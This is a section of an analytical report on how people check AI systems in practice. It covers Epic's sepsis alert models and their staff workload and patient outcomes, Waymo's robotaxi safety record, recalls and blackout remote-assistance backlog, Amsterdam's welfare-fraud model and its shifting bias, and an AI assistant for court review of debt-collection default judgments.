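The model's training data were several years old when COVID-19 arrived. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) compared the number of alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients in hospital fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

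The study did not measure the model's accuracy, so the extra alerts don't prove that it had become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled elective operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been right. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. The fixed threshold may have been the main problem, as it was when Google's mammography AI was used on newer images in London. But even a correct alert could prompt the wrong response, because hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures mainly for bacterial infections.

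### Staff time per case found

None of these studies timed the checks. If a nurse or doctor needed ten minutes to read the record and examine the patient, checking Michigan's 6,971 alerts would have taken about 1,160 hours over ten and a half months, or 3.6 hours a day. That is 83 minutes for each patient with sepsis, or more than six hours for each of the 183 patients whose antibiotics were late. Re-examining patients at every high score would take 18 hours for each case found within four hours.

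Even so, the checks could be worthwhile. Suppose an alert had brought treatment forward by three hours for each of the 183 patients, that 10% of them would otherwise have died, and that delay causes the 4% increase in mortality per hour. Then about two more patients would have survived, or one for every 530 hours of checking. This estimate leaves out the harm from unnecessary antibiotics and assumes that staff respond to every alert, although seven out of eight are false.

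### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients. Its training label is Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on organ dysfunction and suspected infection rather than billing codes.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest independent evaluation. It covered 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. The updated model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same patients. For predictions made before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the updated model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

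Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained version silently at Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts, so alerts could not influence doctors. Over 198,494 encounters, its AUC was 0.89. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the version without local training at three Tufts Medicine hospitals and found an AUC of 0.86. At ten minutes a check, and with one check per flagged patient, the workload would be:

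| Model and hospitals | Sepsis cases flagged | Patients checked per true case | Staff time per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version, four health systems | 60% | 7–14 | 70–140 minutes |
| Revised version, four health systems | 60% | 4–8 | 40–80 minutes |
| Revised version, Mass General Brigham | 82% | 9 | About 90 minutes |
| Revised version, Tufts | 62% | 7 | About 70 minutes |

At the four health systems, the revised model therefore requires roughly half as many checks to find the same share of cases. These figures assume that staff check each patient only once. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed predictions hour by hour, counting an alert as true if sepsis followed within eight hours, they found 24 false alerts for every true one.

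Hospitals can mute further alerts for a patient after the first, as Wong and colleagues recommend. This reduces the number of alerts but can hide useful ones. In Tuttle and colleagues' hourly analysis, muting alerts for eight hours lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later alerts closer to the onset of sepsis.

Local testing matters because the same score means different things in different hospitals. One of the four health systems needed a threshold of 14 to flag 60% of cases, and another needed 37. The model also did better where more patients already had sepsis on arrival. At Mass General Brigham, its AUC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

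Errors also differed by age. At Tufts, the model flagged 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34, among whom sepsis was rare. About a third of the older patients without sepsis would have triggered a false alarm, compared with fewer than 1% of the youngest group. The estimate for younger patients is based on only 54 cases.

Sepsis-3, as these studies computed it, still depends partly on doctors' judgement. It counts only patients for whom a doctor ordered a culture and antibiotics, so a case that nobody suspected counts as "no sepsis". Dutta and colleagues report no significant loss of performance before treatment. Their results support this for predictions made before cultures and antibiotics, but for predictions made before the first lactate test, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision rose, so the comparison may have involved a different mix of patients.

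The alerts may also come later than they appear to. At Mass General Brigham, the median alert came 3.4 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. But in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians who read descriptions of eight real cases would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before that onset. At the four health systems, 10–30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria within an hour of arrival and before a blood count was available. The model can't produce a reliable score for these patients, so the researchers left them out of the accuracy figures.

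### Whether patients do better

Better predictions don't necessarily save lives, and few studies have tested whether they do. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies measured outcomes for real patients.

Despite its poor scores, the first Epic model may have helped patients in one hospital. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which an alert also went to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more days alive and out of hospital. The pharmacist's involvement may explain part of the benefit.

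Before-and-after studies are harder to interpret. One found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts from Epic's model, but Dutta and colleagues warn that greater awareness of sepsis can add milder cases to the count. If 15 of 100 patients with sepsis die, and staff then start to recognise 20 more patients with mild sepsis, all of whom survive, the death rate falls from 15% to 12.5% even though the number of deaths is unchanged.

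*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a system developed at the University of California San Diego and designed to mark unfamiliar cases as "indeterminate" instead of giving them a score. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 patients with sepsis treated before or after two emergency departments adopted it. Together, nurses received an average of 235 alerts a month, fewer than two each, and said they would notify a doctor immediately in over half of cases.

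Mortality was 9.5% with COMPOSER, 17% lower in relative terms than the 11.4% that a statistical model predicted without it. But mortality before adoption was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. The published counts also imply that about 11% more patients a day had sepsis after adoption, while deaths per day hardly changed. Extra winter infections could explain the additional patients, since the later period ran from December to April. Patients' illness scores at onset were similar in both periods, which is evidence against a large influx of milder cases. Only one of the two hospitals had a significant fall in mortality.

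A study of another system, TREWS, followed 590,736 patients at five hospitals. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. However, the patients who got a faster response may have differed in other ways, and every patient in the comparison had an alert, so it can't show what would have happened without the system.

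Randomised trials have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* also covers a trial in a Thai hospital, which found that alerts raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a trial of septic-shock alerts that found almost no difference in early treatment, with rates of 39.0% and 38.9% in the two groups.

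By August 2025, 731 American hospitals were using Epic's revised model, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first one. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured whether the revised model reduces deaths, and both groups call for studies that do.

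## Driverless taxis in construction zones, blackouts and other rare situations

Unlike a sepsis alert, which has no effect until a nurse or doctor responds, the AI in a driverless taxi steers and brakes by itself. People help mainly when the car sends them a question. Waymo, a subsidiary of Alphabet and the leading American provider, has had far fewer injury crashes per mile on city streets than human drivers. But its cars have also passed stopped school buses and driven into closed freeway lanes, and during a blackout in San Francisco they sent questions faster than Waymo's staff could answer them.

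### The crash record

Waymo's September 2026 update covers the 271.3 million miles that its taxis had driven without a human driver by the end of June. It compares the taxis' crashes with an estimate of the crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Both counts include crashes that were someone else's fault.

| | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference | Crashes avoided |
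|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |

The serious-injury figure is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with the 58 expected from the benchmark. That gap is far too large to be due to chance, but with so few crashes the exact percentage could easily change.

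The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 for the benchmark, and 7 with pedestrians, against 93. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against 169 for the benchmark. Rear-end crashes made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and the published totals don't show how often the Waymo was the vehicle in front.

Waymo builds the benchmark from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties it serves. It counts only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road it is studying and gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. The benchmark varies widely by location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

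An estimated 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to include them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better on those measures.

The benchmark excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a reliable comparison. It also has no separate result for deaths. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. At that rate, 271 million miles would result in only three or four deaths, too few to show whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths.

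### Who has checked the figures

Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed journals, and the company releases its data so that others can repeat the calculation. The reinsurer Swiss Re did a partly separate check using insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. The gap was almost as large when the comparison was with people driving recent models. But Swiss Re did this work with Waymo, and three of the six people who wrote an earlier Swiss Re study also co-wrote Waymo's crash papers, so neither study is fully independent.

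Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, raises a different problem in Sataua's *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (2026). Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so past miles may be a poor guide to the current version. Most of the miles are fairly recent, though. Waymo passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), so more than 60% of the total dates from the following year. Still, a single software release can introduce a new error, as one did with school buses in August 2025.

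The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so it compares Waymo with driving as it is now, not with sober, attentive driving. Waymo says it can't easily calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Reimer thinks the average driver is a reasonable starting point, but that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" as they expand.

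Finally, the statistics count only crashes. A taxi that passes a school bus while children are boarding doesn't appear in them unless it is in a collision.

### School buses and a fix that may not have worked

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In September 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping or slowing for such buses. NHTSA describes one case where a car stopped, steered around the front of the bus near children getting off, and continued past the stop arm.

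Waymo explained the mechanism in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the regulator, NHTSA. Its software already had a feature to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, including buses. After the August release changed how the software predicts other road users' behaviour, a car waiting correctly for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the road. The documented cause is therefore a conflict between two parts of the software, not a lack of school buses in the training data. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour and no collisions.

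Waymo had updated the software in every affected car by 17 November 2025, and its December recall of 3,067 vehicles formally recorded that update. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars were now better than human drivers in this situation.

The violations continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating later cases, including one in Austin on 25 March 2026, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools have documented 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one violation, a car kept driving while a student was crossing the street. NHTSA found that most incidents happened after the update was complete.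 On 9 November 2026, it opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Comparing their violation rate with Waymo's requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encounters, and none of these sources gives those numbers. Waymo's safety board considered the human violation rate before it decided on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include that rate.

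### Flooded roads and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. While it worked on a permanent fix, it kept the cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was high.

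Closed freeway lanes have been a more persistent problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases from the spring. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Twelve of the 13 cases happened on two days. Systematic error in a fleet that shares its software is likely to produce clusters like this, because the next car can make the same mistake at the same closure.

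Waymo suspended driverless freeway trips and recalled 3,871 vehicles. It updated the software to recognise construction zones better and give them higher priority, and began resuming freeway driving on 25 June. The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

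On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on U.S. Route 101. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back the traffic behind them. On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways. It called them an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson said the cars had entered these zones despite the restrictions and corrections that followed the May incidents.

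Waymo then suspended driverless freeway trips everywhere. They had been available in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes both:

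- The closed-lane recall has no permanent fix yet, so the cars stay off freeways. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries in these incidents.
- The other recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but something then briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished that update on 6 November.

### What is known about the causes

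Waymo left the space for the cause of the defect blank in its NHTSA recall reports on school buses, floods and the spring lane closures, although its descriptions of the defects give some information. For the closures, Waymo wrote that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. These are different problems, because a car that moves into a coned-off lane to avoid another hazard may have detected the cones. A shortage of training examples could explain why a car failed to recognise a closure, but neither the recall reports nor the DMV's public statements give that as the cause.

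The known incidents are too few to cancel the overall reduction in injuries. The two school systems recorded 25 violations, and there were 24 closed-lane incidents, for a total of 49. Even if all 49 had injured somebody, the total would be far below the 841 injury crashes avoided, though it would nearly equal the 55 serious crashes avoided if every injury had been serious. That is an extreme assumption, since Waymo reported no collisions in the autumn closures or the first school-bus cases. But the list is probably incomplete, and the safety of construction workers and schoolchildren depends heavily on these rare errors.

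It is unknown whether driverless taxis add or remove errors overall on freeways, because Waymo has published neither a crash comparison for freeways nor the rate at which human drivers enter the same closures.

### Finding and simulating rare situations

Most drivers will never encounter an event that happens once in a million miles. Waymo's fleet drives more than four million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), so it would encounter such an event about four times a week. It would encounter an event that happens once in 100 million miles about twice a year.

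Developers of self-driving cars find rare situations by searching their recordings for events such as hard braking, requests for help or moments when another driver did something the software hadn't predicted. They label what happened and can then train the software on those examples more often than such situations occur on the road.

Developers can use a simulator to train the software on situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for on the road. They can replay a recorded drive and change one detail at a time, such as the position of the cones or whether the traffic lights work, or they can create a scene from scratch. The results depend on realistic assumptions about how drivers, pedestrians and police will behave, and developers can only simulate situations they have thought of. Waymo counts simulated miles as part of its software's experience, but it doesn't explain on its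 safety page how it chooses or builds rare cases for training.

Waymo has described simulations in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging for familiar kinds of crash, but they help little in predicting how cars will behave in a new kind of emergency. Testing one car at a time can also miss problems that appear only when hundreds of cars meet the same situation together.

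### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But at some of them, the car first sent a request for a person to confirm it was safe to proceed.

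Waymo had introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time so many came in at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups.

The requests are a form of selective review, and each check normally takes a few seconds. During the blackout, the checks also delayed everyone behind a waiting taxi.

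Some of the stuck vehicles were other taxis. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Answering the fifth car's request doesn't help until the first car in the line moves. Smith also suspects, though he calls this speculation, that companies lack good ways to sort and assign requests when there are too many. If so, delays can grow longer than the staff shortage alone would explain.

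Driverless taxis also make work for police and firefighters. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. Smith argues that emergency services in cities such as San Francisco and Austin are in effect subsidising the taxi service.

### Why 70 people are enough on an ordinary day

Waymo didn't say in its account of the blackout how many people were answering requests. In February 2026, it had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. Half of them work in the United States and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The agents answer questions, and the software decides whether to use the answers. They don't drive the cars or watch them continuously.

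This help takes little staff time per trip. Seventy people on duty around the clock work about 11,800 hours a week, or less than two minutes for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides, including time spent waiting for requests.

Waymo plans its staffing using expected mileage and past request rates by city and time of day, according to its letter to Senator Ed Markey, which his office published with Interiano's *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (2026). This method works when cars need help at different times for unrelated reasons. Suppose each of 3,000 cars sends one request an hour and each request takes an agent half a minute. Agents then receive an average of 50 requests a minute, enough to keep 25 of them busy. If the requests are independent, the number in any one minute will nearly always be between about 35 and 65. Seventy agents can answer 140 a minute, so hardly any car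 has to wait for a free agent.

Now suppose the power fails in one city, and 600 of the cars each reach a dark signal after every two minutes of driving. The other 2,400 cars still need 20 agents, which leaves 50 for the blackout. Those 50 can answer 100 requests a minute.

| Dark signals at which a car sends a request | Average wait for an answer | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|
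| One in five | 30 seconds | About 30 |
| One in two | 2 minutes | 200 |
| Every one | 4 minutes | 400 |

In the last row, 600 cars share 100 answers a minute, so each car gets an answer every six minutes. It drives for two of those minutes and waits for the other four. The agents can keep up if cars request help at fewer than about one in three signals. Above that rate, the number of stationary cars rises quickly.

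The company in this example would need 140 agents to answer a request at every signal without a backlog, and about 115 of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It could also prevent the backlog without hiring anyone by reducing requests to one signal in three. Waymo is taking a similar approach by giving its cars information about regional power failures so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The drawback is that people will check fewer decisions in conditions that the cars seldom meet.

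Another solution is to have fewer taxis on the road. Zoox, a competitor owned by Amazon, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, will reduce the number of available taxis, bring in more staff or transfer requests to another centre. Reducing the number of taxis works best if the company acts early, because cars that are already stuck can't leave the road.

The real blackout may not have created much work in total. If each request took half a minute, 70 agents could answer 7,000 in 50 minutes. Perhaps most of the requests came in a short burst, as Waymo's description suggests. Answers may also have taken much longer than usual, or only some agents may have been certified for this type of request. Waymo hasn't published the figures needed to tell which.

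A larger blackout could also disrupt mobile networks, in which case extra agents would not help. Interiano, an executive at the driverless-truck company Aurora, says its trucks would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if nobody answered. Waymo says its cars can also find a place to pull over if they lose contact, though there may be few such places in a congested city centre.

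### A wrong answer from a remote agent

Agents can give wrong answers even when there are enough of them. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent an agent in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

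This was close to a false correction. The car had stopped correctly, but a person's wrong answer led it to drive on. It happened two months after Waymo's school-bus update, which had removed one cause of its cars passing buses but couldn't prevent an agent from misjudging the scene. Human drivers were hardly a reliable standard either, since five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo did.

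Driverless-car companies say their software rejects unsafe advice. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, uses the Austin case to question this, and asks whether the agent had an American driving licence or received outdated information because of a slow connection. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff can't be the explanation. A slow connection seems unlikely, because Waymo's typical delay from its American centres is 0.15 seconds each way and the bus still had its stop arms out when the car passed. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

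### What the companies won't disclose

Markey's office asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often their cars need remote help, and none gave a figure. Waymo called the information a trade secret, but said that requests per mile had fallen and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers. May Mobility said that such figures aren't comparable between companies and could be misleading.

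That objection is partly right, because Waymo's agents answer questions about whether a car is clean as well as how to get around an obstacle, so a raw total of requests would be a poor measure of safety. Figures for each type of request would be more useful, especially if they included how often agents change what a car does and how often they are wrong. Without them, outsiders can't calculate the agents' catch rate or false-correction rate, or estimate how large an emergency the staff could handle. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says it logs every exchange between an agent and a car and measures how correctly and quickly agents respond.

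## Welfare checks and debt claims in public offices

AI in public offices usually advises staff instead of acting by itself. Amsterdam tested a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, but ended the test when it could not rule out discrimination. In an experiment, law students who used a tool that checked debt-collection files against a list of legal requirements made fewer errors and worked faster. A simulation of food-aid payments in the United States suggests that similar checks could be cheap but would miss some errors however well the AI worked.

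### What Smart Check was for

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can send it to investigators. Investigators may ask for bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced, and these checks can delay payments. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review article reprinted by the Pulitzer Center, reports that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing.

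The city designed Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first selection. It wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the city also wanted to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model that used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. The model combined these facts into a risk score and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated, and a third made the decision, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*.

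### Labels from people already under suspicion

The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, so it contained no information about errors by people the city had not investigated. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, describe the same problem in bail and lending. A court learns whether a defendant offends on bail only if it grants bail, and a bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends. They warn that accuracy measured on the known outcomes may overstate true accuracy.

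An invented example shows how the choice of whom to investigate can distort the labels. Two groups each have 1,000 applicants, and 50 in each group made a serious error, so the true error rate is 5% in both. Caseworkers investigate 200 people in group A, often on weak suspicion, and find 40 errors. They investigate only 100 in group B, on stronger evidence, and find 30. If the developers label the uninvestigated applicants as lawful, group A appears riskier, with 40 errors per 1,000 people against 30. If they leave those applicants out, group B appears riskier, because 30% of its investigations found an error against 20% in group A.

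*Improving Fair Predictions Using Variational Inference In Causal Models* (2020) took the first approach with Dutch welfare data, treating everyone without a repayment claim as lawful. Once the city finds someone at fault, it stops their payments, which lowers their recorded income. The paper notes that this creates a risk of label leakage like that in the first Epic sepsis model.

Amsterdam took the second approach and trained its model only on people it had investigated. More than half of them were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of the people they screened. The city also admitted that the labels depended on subjective judgement, so the model could learn any bias the caseworkers had.

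Liu and colleagues show that weighting can correct for selection if the recorded facts fully explain who was selected. That assumption would fail if a caseworker selected someone on a hunch that was not recorded in the file.

### The first model and its repair

The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

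The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which organisations rarely do before they introduce AI. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

Whether the model was biased against non-Dutch applicants depends on the measure. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
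| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model was biased against Dutch applicants. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data had the label "investigation worthy". When the rates differ like this, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The same figures imply that the model misclassified about four in ten people in each group.

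To correct the bias, the city changed how much each training example counted. Suppose 40 of 100 Western applicants and 60 of 100 non-Western ones have the label "investigation worthy". If each of those 40 counts as 1.25 people and each of the 60 as 0.83, each group contributes about 50 people with the label. Applicants without the label get the opposite adjustment. Nationality then no longer predicts the label in the training data, so the model is less likely to rely on facts that merely stand in for nationality. But reweighting doesn't correct individual labels that are wrong.

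In tests, this removed almost all of the difference between Western and non-Western applicants on the city's chosen measure. But it widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong and increased the disadvantage for full-time parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the model could still treat smaller groups unfairly, such as women with a migration background. But in internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city went ahead with a live pilot.

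### What the live pilot found

The city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model in 2023. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. Its bias had reversed and affected the same groups as the caseworkers' bias. The model also flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right.

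The mismatch between the training data and ordinary applications probably explains the extra flags. Suppose half of the training cases but only 7% of new applications needed investigation, and the two sets were otherwise alike. A score that meant a 56% chance of needing investigation in the training data would then mean about a 9% chance among new applications. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold would have fixed this easily, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

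Some of the reversal may have been due to chance. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 200 of the 1,600 applicants, and half of all applicants were women. A 22% gap would mean it wrongly flagged about 110 women and 90 men. A gap at least that large would occur about one time in eight even if the model treated men and women equally.

The city gives a more favourable account on its research site, openresearch.amsterdam. It reports that the final evaluation found fewer false positives and apparently better performance than the old method, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The drop in false positives is hard to reconcile with Lighthouse Reports' finding of more flags with about the same share correct, which would mean more people were wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports' account is easier to check because it published its data and code, but it relied on the city to run its tests, and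 the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

The comparison with caseworkers is also uncertain. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed the same applications. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the caseworkers' results came from an earlier period, when the applications may have been different.

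All the accounts agree that the city could not show that the model was free of discrimination. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible, stopped the pilot in November 2023 for that reason, though some of the team wanted another year of testing. An advisory council that included welfare recipients had called for the project to end in March 2022, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

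The project cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. Amsterdam stopped the pilot and went back to selection by caseworkers, whose bias it had measured. This avoided adding a new source of error but did not reduce the caseworkers' bias.

### Checking debt claims against a list

A default judgment is a court's ruling for one side because the other did not respond. In Los Angeles, defendants respond in only 6% of debt-collection cases, so court staff are often the only people who check a creditor's claim for mistakes. They handle up to 30,000 requests a year and spend an average of four minutes on each, although a file has about 55 pages.

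Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, first measured how many errors this process left. They audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys old debts. In 4%, a major defect should have prevented the judgment, for instance because the claim was too old. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected first. (A case could have more than one kind of error.)

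Three trained law students independently checked each case in the sample against written guidelines, and the researchers used the majority answer as the correct one, rather than the court's past decision. This avoids selective labels, because the students checked every case in the sample, not just those someone had found suspicious.

They then built an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it finds the relevant pages and extracts quotations or tables. The software discards any passage it can't locate in the original file. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with links to the evidence.

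For the experiment, 66 other law students had 80 minutes of training. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case, which produced 204 reviews for each condition. The last column below is worked out from the published rates:

| Requirement | Correct, alone | Correct, with AI | AI by itself | Time saved | Defects missed, alone and with AI |
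|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and legal time limit | 78% | 88% | 87% | 34% | 3 and 1 of 32 |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% | 30% | 3 and 2 of 14 |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% | 31% | 6 and 7 of 19 |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% | 18% | 3 and 3 of 6 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% | 7% | No defects |
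| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% | 30% | No defects |
| Amount consistent with the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% | 24% | 7 and 1 of 18 |

The improvements in accuracy were statistically significant for the first three requirements. The time savings were significant for five requirements, ranging from 24% to 34%, but not for the record of ownership or the proof of agreement. Students saved the most time where they had to search many pages for a particular fact.

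Students worked faster with the assistant, but there is no sign that this made them miss more defects. Across all requirements, they missed 22 of 89 defects alone and 14 with the assistant. Six of the eight extra defects they caught concerned the amount claimed. The paper's text describes the change for that requirement as only one or two cases, but its table implies six reviews. The numbers are too small to show whether the assistant helps people find each kind of defect.

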